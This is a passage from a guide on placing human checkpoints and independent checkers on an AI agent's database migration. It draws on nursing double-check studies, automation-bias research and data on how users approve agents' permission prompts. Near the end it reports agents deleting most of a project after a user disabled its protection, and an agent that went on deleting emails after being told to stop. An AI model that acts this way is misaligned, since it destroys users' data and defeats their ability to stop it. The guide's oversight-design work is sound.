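Suppose step 5 of the example is irreversible. Under the time-saving schedule, the agent runs straight through to step 5 after the check at step 2. Steps 3 and 4 both succeed 76.5% of the time (0.9 × 0.85), so step 5 runs on a wrong state 23.5% of the time. A check after step 4 adds about 0.30 units to each attempt from step 2. With a perfect checker, the check is worth adding once H exceeds 1.3 units, only slightly more than the time one check takes.

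If the checker misses one error in eight, the threshold rises to about 1.5 units. Even a checker who misses nine errors in ten is worth having if the harm exceeds about 13 units. These thresholds are slightly too low because they leave out the time that missed errors take up later. Still, losing a customer database would be far worse than spending time on 13 short checks.

If a checker can miss errors, a "verified" state can still be wrong. When the checker misses one error in eight, the check after step 4 passes about 2.9 wrong states for every 76.5 right ones, so 3.7% of the states that pass are wrong. The original formula assumes that none are. Step 5 still needs other protection against its own mistakes.

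In the earlier migration example, about 59 unnoticed errors per 1,000 runs reached step 7. Suppose a half-hour check costs $50 and misses 30% of errors, and that deleting the old copy despite an error costs $500,000. The check then prevents about $20,000 of expected loss per run. It would break even if only one run in 7,000 reached step 7 with an error.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for the share of an agent's actions that a person should review. The formula assumes that harm per action rises as more actions go unreviewed, because errors spread through other unreviewed work. In its examples, when the expected harm of an action is about a third of the cost of reviewing it, the best policy is to review about a fifth of all actions. The best policy is to review almost every action when expected harm reaches 80% of the review cost, and every action when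 it exceeds the review cost.

That formula gives every action the same expected harm, but the migration's steps differ too much for that. Its simplest version is more useful when applied to one action at a time. A person should review any action whose expected harm exceeds the cost of the review.

A single check just before the irreversible step may miss harm that built up earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a study of approval screens, found that reviewers got no better at catching violations that depended on several intermediate steps. Zhou and colleagues' participants spent 38% less time on each check when checks came during the run, because they had to consider only the latest steps. Adding checks everywhere would undo this benefit, since people who face too many requests stop reading them closely.

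### Deciding before the results are visible

Someone who has seen a result may judge the method by whether they like the result. Scientists guard against this by committing to a question and method in advance. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) built such commitments into a system that uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to do social science research.

The workflow stops three times for a person to make a decision. The person first selects the research question, before seeing any estimates, and then approves the plan for separating cause from correlation, before seeing the final estimates. At the third stop, the person sees the results and decides whether the study is fit to publish. Fixed code prepares the data and runs the statistics, so the language model only proposes, criticises and writes.

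Zhu and colleagues compared this system with a version that had no gates and let the model write its own analysis code. Each version carried out 25 studies on each of four datasets, for a total of 200 studies. Three experts, who did not know which version had produced each study, judged whether the data could answer the question, whether the causal argument was credible, and whether the text matched the results. They found critical failures in 72% of the studies without gates and 16% of the studies with gates.

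The 16% makes the gated system look more accurate than it was, because Zhu and colleagues did not count a study as a failure if the person refused to publish it. The experts rejected the causal argument in 35 of the 100 gated runs, so the failure count omits at least 19 defective runs, presumably because the person withheld them. If Zhu and colleagues had counted every defective study, the comparison would have been 72% against at least 35%. Stopping bad studies is the purpose of a gate, but they don't report how many runs the gates stopped, or whether any of those were sound.

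A further 80 runs on two of the datasets separated the gates from the fixed code, with 20 runs for each combination.

| Failure rate | With human gates | Without human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the model | 45% | 70% |

Both changes seem to help, and the fixed code seems to help more. But the groups are small, and the difference between 20% and 35% is four failed runs against seven. This comparison also favors the gates, because withheld studies again do not count as failures.

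The gap between the two systems was widest, at 16% against 88%, on a population register from Qing-dynasty China. A search of the medical literature for the register's name found only two results. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that human judgement helps most where the model has seen little similar material. The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on four datasets and isn't consistent. UK Biobank, the best known of the four, had a wider gap than a Chinese retirement survey with far fewer results in the same search.

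Zhu and colleagues switched the gates on or off but never moved them to a point after the results, so the experiment can't show how much the early timing contributed. They also didn't measure how long the gatekeepers took, what they focused on, or whether two of them would have made the same decision.

Even when an early gate sets the standard, a person still has to check the outcome at a later one, as one of their own cases shows. The system proposed to measure the effect of a rural health insurance scheme on inflammation by comparing rural with urban residents. That works only if the two groups were following similar trends before the scheme began, and a statistical test showed that they were not. Early drafts understated the problem, and the person rejected the study at the third gate.

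The migration can use both kinds of gate. During step 6, customers are locked out while the agent compares the old tables with the new ones. If 40 of 200,000 records are missing, an engineer who wants to reopen the shop may decide that the loss is acceptable. The database's owner can avoid that pressure by setting the standard before step 6, when nobody knows how many records will be missing. For example, the owner could require that no customer or unpaid order be missing. The script can then check the new tables against this standard and block the application's switch to them if they fail.

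### Where the migration stops for a person

The migration needs three human checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | What the person decides | What the check can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| After step 1 | Which database the request means | Four steps of work on the wrong database |
| Before step 6 | Whether the backup, restore test and trial run are good enough, and which differences will stop the switch | Damage to the live data |
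| Before step 7 | Whether the comparison and a week of trading have revealed missing records | Permanent loss |

The first checkpoint saves more time than it takes. Suppose the agent picks the wrong database in 2% of runs, steps 2 to 5 take four hours, and nobody would otherwise notice the mistake until step 6. Asking the owner then takes perhaps two minutes and saves an average of almost five minutes of wasted work per run. The other two checkpoints would be worth having even if they saved no time, because of the harm they can prevent.

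A person doesn't have to approve steps 2 to 5 one by one, because a program can confirm every time, with almost no effort, that the backup restores and that the trial ran on the copy. The automatic guards in *Look Before You Leap* (2026), which check shell commands and code edits before an agent runs them, take microseconds to milliseconds. The paper also found that when a guard can't check an action against the content it affects, some failures stay silent and no later test, review or repair fully recovers them. That is a reason to run automatic checks before each action as well.

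The company should revise the checkpoints as its logs grow. If half of all first errors come from the script in step 4, a person should read the script before the trial run in step 5. If the owner's answer after step 1 has matched the agent's choice in several hundred runs, the company might let the agent start the backup while it waits for the answer. The company should keep the checkpoint before step 7 no matter how many runs succeed.

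## Decide whether a step needs a second person

At the checkpoint before step 7, one person is responsible for catching a hidden error before it causes a permanent loss. The obvious way to strengthen the checkpoint is to add a second person, and the arithmetic looks very favorable. If the executor makes an error in 1 run in 100 and a checker misses 1 error in 10, only 1 run in 1,000 ends with an uncaught error (0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001).

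The executor and the checker may not fail independently, because whatever misled the executor may also mislead the checker. Dependence is the degree to which the executor's failure makes the checker's failure more likely. THERP, Swain and Guttmann's method for nuclear plants, has a formula for each of five levels of dependence. In these formulas, N is the chance that the checker would miss an error if the two failed independently.

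| Dependence | Chance that the checker misses the executor's error | With N = 0.1 | Errors that get through in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | N | 0.10 | 10 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 0.145 | about 15 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 0.23 | 23 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 0.55 | 55 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100 |

The formulas for low, moderate and high dependence give the checker's chance of failing when the executor has failed, as a weighted average of certain failure and the checker's usual chance of failure, N. Certain failure has a weight of one-twentieth under low dependence, one-seventh under moderate and one-half under high. Like THERP's other figures, the formulas are better for comparing two arrangements than for predicting a failure rate.

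Separating the two people can therefore catch more errors than making the checker more careful. When dependence is high, training that halves N to 0.05 reduces the number of errors that get through only from 55 to about 53, while lowering the dependence to moderate, without that training, reduces it to 23. With no dependence, the same training reduces the number from 10 to 5.

In an independent check, the checker doesn't see the executor's answer or reasoning first. This should make them less likely to make the same mistake, but it can't rule that out. Two people who separately read the same ambiguous change request may still choose the same wrong database.

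### What two nurses catch

Hospitals have the most experience with second checkers, because many require two nurses to check a dangerous drug before a patient receives it. An older trial on three geriatric wards in Australia covered about 129,000 doses over 46 weeks. There were 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with one nurse checking and 2.12 with two. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* (Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer, 2018) reports that the trial's researchers questioned whether such a small difference mattered clinically. The trial counted some kinds of error only if a nurse reported them, so the true rates were probably higher.

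On these figures, the extra nurse prevented 0.86 errors per 1,000 doses. A separate estimate for a geriatric ward is that double-checking takes 17 hours per 1,000 doses. If it took as long in the trial, preventing each error took about 20 hours of nursing time. That would be easier to justify for a fatal overdose than for a missed vitamin tablet.

Later research hasn't settled the question. Reviewers who searched the literature up to October 2018 found 13 quantitative studies, of which three were good. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no significant difference, and the other measured only how often nurses did the checks. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. In a reply, *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices in the United States agrees that good studies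 are scarce but argues that hospitals should keep using independent checks judiciously.

In the simulation study that found no significant difference, 33% of the pairs assigned to double-check caught a wrong dose, compared with 9% in the single-check group. That result favours double-checking, but only 43 pairs took part, and the two groups gave different drugs, so the drug itself may have made some nurses more careful.

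At a children's hospital in Sydney, observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent check for 3,563 of these doses, but almost all the checks were "primed", medical researchers' term meaning that one nurse told the other something about what to expect, such as the name of the drug. A primed check is a form of collaborative check, in which the executor and checker work through the item together or share the answer.

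Where policy required a check, there were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without a complete one. These rates are high partly because departures from hospital procedure counted as errors. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and conditions, the results were compatible with anything from a 35% decrease in the odds of an error with double-checking to a 21% increase.

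The Sydney results are weak support for independent checks, although *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of how to get nurses to check properly, cites them for that purpose. The study suggests that collaborative checks achieved little, but only 36 of the required checks were fully independent, too few to show whether independence would have helped.

When policy let nurses choose whether to have a dose double-checked, the double-checked doses had fewer errors, at 29 per 100 compared with 37 for the rest. Nurses may have asked for a check when they were unsure, so the checks would have gone to the doses that needed them. They were also less likely to ask while doing something else, so calmer conditions could explain part of the difference.

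The same problem affects a more favourable result from two intensive care units in Rio de Janeiro. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* (Machado, Henrique and colleagues, 2024) found missed doses in 11 of 260 double-checked prescriptions (4%) and 27 of 192 that were not double-checked (14%). The paper describes this as a 30% reduction, but the ratio of the two rates is 0.30, which is a 70% reduction. A nurse who is too busy to give a dose may also be too busy to double-check the prescription, so double-checking may account for only part of the difference.

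The clearest test of independent checks is a randomised simulation published in 2026, with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals and 640 chances to catch a planted error. Nurses checking alone caught 66.3% of the errors. Pairs checking independently caught 77.7% but took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

Only nurses with at least five years' experience benefited, improving from 63% to 82.5%. Less experienced nurses went from 73% to 67%, a drop that could be due to chance. They also caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they checked first in a pair, which suggests they tried less hard when they knew a colleague would check too.

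The simulation also allows a rough estimate of dependence. Nurses working alone missed 33.7% of errors. If the nurses in a pair had each missed errors at that rate independently, the pair would have missed 11.4%. The pairs missed 22.3%, and the formula for high dependence predicts 22.5%. The match is partly luck, because the formula doesn't allow for a nurse who makes less effort in a pair. Still, a designer who assumes no dependence just because the procedure labels the check "independent" will probably overestimate how many errors the pair will catch.

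### Errors that are hard for everyone to see

Two people can independently miss the same errors because some errors are hard to see. A 2014 experiment from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, shows how large this effect can be. In *The Effect of Job Performance Aids on Quality Assurance*, Fosshage asked 24 people, none of whom did quality assurance in their normal work, to watch an assembler build two Lego patterns and speak up if they noticed an error. The assembler was meant to make seven deliberate mistakes in each pattern, but left one out on three occasions.

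| Fault | Caught | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Right pieces, wrong arrangement | 94 of 95 | 99% |
| Right piece, wrong place or orientation | 38 of 48 | 79% |
| Wrong piece, without markings | 32 of 46 | 70% |
| Wrong piece, with different markings | 44 of 144 | 31% |
| All faults | 208 of 333 | 62% |

The range was even wider for individual faults, from 8% to 100%. In a typical marking fault, a yellow piece with a pattern on one side replaced a plain yellow piece of the same size. Observers caught one marking fault 83% of the time, but Fosshage had designed that one to be noticed. They caught the other five only 20% of the time.

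Suppose two such observers had watched every build without communicating. Each would miss 37% of the faults on average, and both would miss 25%, calculated fault by fault and then averaged. Multiplying the average miss rates gives only 14% (0.37 × 0.37) because it ignores how much the faults differ in difficulty. The observers would almost never both miss an easy fault, but they would both miss the hardest one 84% of the time. Their misses would look highly dependent, even though neither observer affected the other.

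A third observer of the same kind would also do little to catch the hardest faults. A different method, such as a machine that reads the markings, would help more. In the migration, the equivalent of the yellow piece is a database with the right tables and plausible records but the wrong identifier. If the owner confirmed the right database, the script's identifier check in step 6 will catch this fault every time, whereas another engineer looking at the same screen may see nothing unusual.

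Telling people what to look for may also help, if the instruction is specific. Fosshage gave the observers a checklist of wrong pieces, positions and orientations to look for in one of their two builds, but it had only a limited effect. In a hospital experiment, adding a specific instruction to check the patient's identification raised detection of identity errors by 65 percentage points. So "check the target" is probably too vague for the migration, and "read the database identifier aloud and compare it with the one on the change request" is better.

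The experiment tested novices watching toy bricks, so its results can't be used to estimate how often an engineer will miss a bad migration. It also had no group of independent checkers for comparison. It is more useful for showing that a checker needs a separate miss rate for each important kind of error. An engineer who catches 90% of syntax errors may catch a much smaller share of records attached to the wrong customer.

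### Checking separately or together

In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) had 198 participants work in pairs for 32 minutes to find misrouted trains. Participants were more accurate when they checked independently than when they collaborated. They also did better when they only had to match items than when they had to combine and analyse information. Interruptions were not associated with performance.

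This study supports the advice to keep the two people's answers apart, and its setting is closer to supervising an automated process than a hospital ward is. It doesn't show that either arrangement works better than one careful person. Across nine earlier studies outside healthcare, pairs were no better than individuals at finding errors, though most of the studies were small, and some involved pairs monitoring automation, which raises its own problems.

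The executor's answer can mislead the checker. *Check Mate* (Watson and Sides, 2018), a paper on human checks in hazardous industries, describes how a checker who receives information in advance can form a false expectation and miss the error. If an agent reports "target confirmed: customers-main", the checker will probably look for that name, find it, and agree. A checker who first has to work out which database the request means will look at the request.

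Sharing the job can also weaken each person's sense of responsibility. Schwappach and colleagues surveyed 274 cancer nurses at three Swiss hospitals. Of these, 49% agreed that a double check shares the responsibility, and 95% found it reassuring that a colleague would check dangerous drugs they had prepared. Only 15% admitted they sometimes relied too much on the other person, but 30% said some of their colleagues did. The survey measured beliefs, so it can't show how often these attitudes caused an error.

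Watson and Sides worked with a British nuclear operator where people checking a superior's work might not raise their concerns. Staff had also come to treat two-person checks as a superficial routine, which made them respect other safety-critical checks less, including independent ones. Adding a weak check to every step could therefore lead people to take the strong check before step 7 less seriously.

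A colleague can stop someone from acting on a justified doubt. In the simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, some partners falsely reassured or hurried a nurse who had raised a concern, and that nurse might have looked again if working alone.

People can also miss an error when they check exactly the right item. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, nurses had a chance to catch 29 errors by double-checking before the errors reached the simulated patient. The double checks stopped none of them. In 14 cases, the nurses discussed the incorrect step and still didn't recognise the mistake. A resuscitation leaves little time to think, so these are close to the worst conditions for a check.

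Familiarity makes errors look normal. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, a nurse defended skipping the full process for an unchanged dose by saying "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". The habit lasts because the dose usually is right. An engineer who has approved 50 sound migrations has the same reason to expect the next one to be sound.

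Collaborative checks also have advantages. They can be quicker, because the executor can show the checker where to look. They can prevent mistakes by making two people agree on an action before either performs it. Watson and Sides call this peer-checking and note that a colleague may see hazards that the executor, absorbed in the task, does not. Having company may also make people try harder. Nihei, Terashima and colleagues (2002) summarise some theories that predict better work in pairs for this reason and others that predict less effort.

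The strongest reason for the checker to talk to the executor is that the executor may have information the checker lacks. Suppose the migration script deliberately merges duplicate customer accounts. A checker who only compares totals will find 1,200 customers missing and stop a sound migration. The executor can explain the difference in a minute. But an executor, especially an agent, can explain away a real loss just as fluently.

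The two people can get most of both benefits by working separately before they talk. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* recommends that the checker start from the original order and finish before seeing a colleague's verification. For dose calculations, ISMP Canada advises working "from scratch", without knowing the earlier method or result. In the migration, the checker would write down how many customers should be in the new tables before seeing the agent's figure, then ask about any difference. If the checker changes their answer after the conversation, the log should contain both answers and the evidence that led to the change.

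Requiring a written answer also makes the check harder to fake. *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks*, an article by the British human-factors consultancy Human Reliability, recommends recording a value such as a pressure instead of just initialling a form. The advice comes mainly from practice, but the reasoning is sound, because someone can tick a box marked "counts match" without looking at either count.

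Most of this evidence comes from pairs of people, and some of it may not hold when an agent carries out the step. Sharing responsibility seemed to make the less experienced nurses careless, but it may not have that effect on an agent. The checker is still a person, who can be misled by a confident answer, rely on someone else, or come to see a familiar error as normal.

### A rule for adding a checker

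The evidence doesn't justify adding a person to every step or removing all second checks. Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective* argues for ending mandatory double checks. It cites a hospital that stopped requiring them for high-risk drugs and found no increase in errors, length of stay or in-hospital deaths among 4,417 children over 40 months. This is good evidence that a routine requirement may achieve little, but weaker evidence about a rare and catastrophic error, which might not show up among 4,417 patients.

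A designer can compare what a checker would prevent with what the checker would cost. This extends the earlier condition for a check before an irreversible step, which counted only the time spent. Another checker is worth adding when:

q × (1 − u) × H > C + D + (1 − q) × a × S

As before, q is the chance that an error is present, u is the chance that the checker misses it, and H is the harm if the error goes through. On the right, C is the cost of the checker's time and D is the loss from the delay. The checker may also stop work that was fine. The probability of this is a, and the resulting loss is S.

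The value of q has to exclude errors that existing checks already catch, or the designer will credit the new checker with catching them. The value of u also has to account for the new checker's dependence on the earlier one. If a checker would miss 10% of errors alone but dependence on the earlier checker is high, u rises from 0.10 to 0.55, and the check is worth half as much as it appeared to be.

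Waiting for a required check can do serious harm. Human Reliability's article describes a hospital patient who went without food for more than a day because staff had to confirm the position of her feeding tube with an X-ray. The hospital had a good reason for this rule, because a misplaced tube elsewhere had sent food into a patient's lungs. But no radiographer was available when she needed one. Anyone who adds a compulsory checker should also plan for times when that person is unavailable.

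Wrong stops are easy to overlook because they don't appear in incident reports. If two checkers can each stop the work, and each wrongly stops 5% of sound runs independently of the other, together they will wrongly stop almost 10%. People who face many false alarms may also start to dismiss real ones, which raises u.

The rule also assumes that the executor's error rate stays the same after a checker is added. If the checker catches 45% of errors, as under high dependence with N = 0.1, the benefit disappears once the executor makes 1.8 times as many errors (1 / 0.55). If the checker catches only 10%, a 12% increase in the executor's errors is enough to cause net harm. The company can watch for such an increase by recording how many errors the executor makes before the check, as well as how many remain afterward.

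When a check fails, organisations are tempted to add another. The same article describes a site that kept adding checks of the same item until it had seven. The author admits that the number may be exaggerated, but the mistake is recognisable. The checkers all worked together, so each could assume that someone else was checking properly. Before adding a person, the company should ask whether the existing checker has the right information, enough time and a way to stop the work.

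### Step 1: identify the target

Suppose the agent picks the wrong database in 2% of runs, and migrating the wrong one would cost $100,000 if the mistake were not caught later. The database's owner, working independently, would miss 10% of wrong choices. The figures for these two steps are illustrative.

The company could send the owner the agent's choice and ask for a yes or no. If this creates high dependence, the owner catches 45% of the errors and prevents an average loss of $900 per run. If the owner names the database before seeing the agent's choice, the owner catches 90% and prevents an average loss of $1,800. Both checks take a few minutes, but the second saves the company $900 more per run.

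The identifier check in step 6 also depends completely on the owner's answer. If the owner approves the wrong database, the check will pass and the script will run on that database.

Even so, step 1 probably doesn't need another person. After the owner's independent answer, a wrong target remains in 0.2% of runs, for an average loss of $200 per run. A program can compare the number of customers in the chosen database with the number in the billing system, which doesn't depend on how the owner read the request. If this check catches 90% of the remaining errors, the average loss falls to $20. Adding another engineer could save at most that $20, and 15 minutes of their time would cost about $25.

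If the owner and the agent name different databases, the agent should not choose between them. The owner may have used an old name for the same database, and comparing the identifiers would show this in seconds. If the identifiers also differ, someone has to clarify the request before the backup starts.

### Step 7: delete the old copy

Deleting the old copy is different because nobody can repair an error afterward. In the earlier example, about 59 unnoticed errors per 1,000 runs reached this step without a record comparison or a week of trading. If those two precautions expose 95% of the errors, about 3 per 1,000 runs remain. One person who misses 30% of errors lets through about 0.9 per 1,000 runs. If each would cost $500,000, the average remaining loss is about $440 per run.

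Another person with the same 30% miss rate would prevent part of this loss, depending on how closely the two checkers' failures are linked.

| Dependence between the two checkers | Chance that the added checker misses the error | Average loss prevented per run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | $310 |
| Moderate | 40% | $265 |
| High | 65% | $155 |
| Complete | 100% | $0 |

The added checker's half hour costs $50. If the checker also wrongly stops 5% of sound deletions, at $1,000 each, the average total is about $100 per deletion. A short delay adds almost nothing to that, because the old tables aren't in anyone's way. So the added checker is worth having unless dependence is close to complete.

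The result depends on how well the earlier precautions work. If the comparison and the week of trading expose 98% of errors instead of 95%, an independent checker prevents about $125 in losses per run and is barely worth the cost. A highly dependent checker prevents about $60 and isn't worth it. The company should therefore work on the comparison and the waiting period first. But the calculation treats one loss of $500,000 as equal to 5,000 losses of $100. A small company that couldn't survive the large loss should add the independent checker even when the average savings are close to the cost.

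To keep the two checks largely independent, the two people shouldn't sit together and read the agent's summary, and each should record a decision before seeing the other's. One could run the agreed comparison queries while the other picks 50 customers from the billing system and looks for their recent orders in the new tables. Both methods can reveal missing records, and a mistake in the comparison query wouldn't affect the sample check. Checking 50 customers would rarely reveal a handful of missing records among 200,000, so the sample mainly helps catch widespread damage that the query misses.

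The company loses this protection if one person looks only for missing records and the other looks only for applications that still use the old tables, because only one person then checks for each error, even though two have signed. Dividing the work this way may be sensible when the workload is heavy, but the company should then count it as a single check of each item.

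## Plan for how people behave when they approve an agent's actions

The two people who approve the deletion in step 7 protect the data only if they are paying attention. By then they may have answered dozens of approval requests from the same agent, nearly all of them harmless. Psychologists have studied people in similar situations since the 1940s, first at radar screens and later in cockpits and control rooms. Several of their findings apply to people who approve an agent's actions.

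### How attention fails

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Complacency is the closely related tendency to monitor a machine too little because it has worked so far. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. That is the normal situation of an engineer who answers an agent's prompts while writing something else. Both faults affect experts as well as beginners, and practice alone doesn't cure complacency.

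Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a test of automation bias by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, who put 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator. All the students had the same instruments, which were always right. Half also had an automated aid that announced events they needed to respond to, but it occasionally failed. When it failed to announce an event, the students with the aid responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it.

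Warnings about automation bias often leave out the benefits of automated aids. *Automation*, a report on the same line of research, states that participants with the aid were right 88.67% of the time and those without it 83.68%. The report's wording doesn't make clear whether these averages include the events that the aid got wrong. Still, the aid clearly helped on ordinary events, and designers have to weigh that benefit against the harm from the few it missed.

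Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, distinguish wrong advice from missing advice. An agent gives wrong advice if it asks to delete old database tables that it describes as unused, when an application still reads them. The advice is missing if the agent treats the deletion as routine cleanup and never asks for approval, so someone who only answers requests has no chance to catch it.

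Attention also falls over time. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had observers watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in equal steps, one a second, and report the rare occasions when it jumped twice as far. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that. Most of the decline came early, so cutting the session from two hours to one would have lowered the average miss rate only from about 24% to 21%. Unlike the dial, an approval request requires a click every time, which keeps the reviewer active but doesn't ensure that they read the request.

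People are also more likely to miss things they rarely find. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for a tool in cluttered images that resembled luggage X-rays. When half of the images contained a tool, the searchers missed 7% of the tools. When one image in a hundred did, they missed 30%. People who almost always answer "nothing there" start to answer too soon. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff later let people take back their last answer, and most of the effect disappeared, although other researchers found that people still missed some rare targets. This suggests delaying a deletion for a minute after approval, a simple safeguard that gives the reviewer time to cancel.

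The last problem is loss of situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task with different amounts of automation. When the system made the decisions, people noticed about as much as those who decided for themselves, but understood it less well. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object in plain view on the road. They apparently didn't intervene because they expected the car to deal with it.

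The engineer who joins the migration at step 7 is in a similar position. If the agent rewrote the script after the trial in step 5, the engineer could see two matching record counts and not realise that nobody tested the version that ran.

### Two people watching the same automation

In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss an event that the aid failed to announce, and just as likely to follow the aid when other information contradicted it.

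Teaching people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but it did not reduce the number of events they missed. Parasuraman and Manzey are therefore right that training can't prevent automation bias, though their conclusion is easy to overstate. A company can train reviewers to question an agent's recommendations, but it needs another way to show them what the agent never mentioned, such as a program that lists every change to the database.

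Dietrich Manzey's research group in Berlin has studied human redundancy, in which several people monitor the same system. In its experiments, people who believed a partner was monitoring the same automation cross-checked it less often than people who worked alone. Psychologists call this social loafing, and the less experienced nurses in the hospital simulation behaved similarly.

A modest loss of effort can cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 60% of harmful requests. Two reviewers who kept up that standard and failed independently would catch 84%. If each relaxed and caught only 37%, the pair would catch 60%, the same as one reviewer working alone, but with twice as many people. These rates are illustrative, but the risk that reviewers relax is another reason for the two people who check step 7 to keep separate written records.

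### What people do with an agent's requests

Evidence about agents themselves now comes from incident reports, surveys and usage logs. Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of file misuse and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. A few of those 80 were also among the 31 in which the request gave the user too little information to judge it. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

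Some reports describe users turning off protections. Several coding tools run commands in a sandbox, which limits the files a command can reach. When a command fails there, the tool offers to rerun it outside the sandbox, and after enough of these offers some users turn the sandbox off altogether. One Cursor user disabled delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

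Incident reports can't show how often approvals fail, and these 290 reports give little reason to put most of the blame on users. Weak guardrails or rigid settings in the tools contributed to the incidents in 218 reports, and mistakes by the model contributed in 168.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

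| What respondents said about permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| They read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim requests | 33.6% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges | 76.6% |
| They look harder at unexpected requests | 63.6% |

One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the requests were so alike that "I stopped caring". Another said careful reading was exhausting, and a third approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something. Checking deletions more closely is a sensible way to use limited attention, but it works only if the reviewer can tell from the request that something will be deleted.

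People probably overstate how careful they are. In the same survey, 73% said they fully understood what their agents did, but almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. The two groups differ, so the comparison is rough. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or time pressure rather than a settled preference, so a tool that learns from past approvals could turn a tired reviewer's habits into permanent rules.

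Logs avoid the problem of self-reporting. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. A later post, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips these prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

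Experienced users approve actions automatically more often than new users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

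### What the logs leave out

A log records that someone approved an action, but not whether they should have. The approval rate therefore doesn't measure how well a reviewer catches harmful requests. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and the reviewer approves 97%. The 30 refusals could include all 10 harmful requests or none of them.

Measuring missed errors requires knowing which requests are harmful. In a study with 1,053 paid professional testers, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour was being measured. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

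The testers worked in a practice environment, not on their own projects, so engineers protecting a live database would probably do better. Anthropic also used the result to justify a product change. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If faster clickers were more likely to reach 50 prompts, some of the decline may reflect who they were rather than how long they had worked. But even with a catch rate three times as high, testers would have approved most of the dangerous commands.

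The same post compares real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. The figure was 2.4% for those in auto mode, where a classifier blocks agent actions it judges risky. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

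### Reasons for a more hopeful reading

A high approval rate may mean that the agent makes good proposals. If 97% of an agent's requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97%. Anthropic says most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. In a sample of almost a million tool calls from its customers, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, so careless approval of the other 99.2% may rarely cause lasting damage.

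Users also seem to pay more attention to requests that deserve it. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject a safe plan just because they prefer another approach, but users who reject this many plans are evidently reading them. This supports asking for approval of a plan or a finished piece of work instead of each command.

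Anthropic argues that experienced users still supervise agents, but now do it by letting them run and stepping in when something goes wrong. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent while it works. This is a reasonable way to supervise software development, where a mistake usually wastes a few minutes and version control can restore the files.

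The interruption figures don't measure how good that supervision is, because an interruption doesn't prove that anyone spotted a dangerous action. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause, 32% were users supplying missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Some users wanted to take over the next step. Automatic approval also allows more actions within each turn, so people could interrupt a larger share of turns while checking a smaller share of actions.

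Supervision by interrupting also fails when the harm takes only a moment. PocketOS lost its volume to a single call, so there was no time to interrupt. An agent may also keep going when told to stop, as Summer Yue's did while deleting emails. In the migration, supervision by interrupting suits steps 2 to 5 but can't replace the checkpoints before steps 6 and 7.

### How many reviewers the requests need

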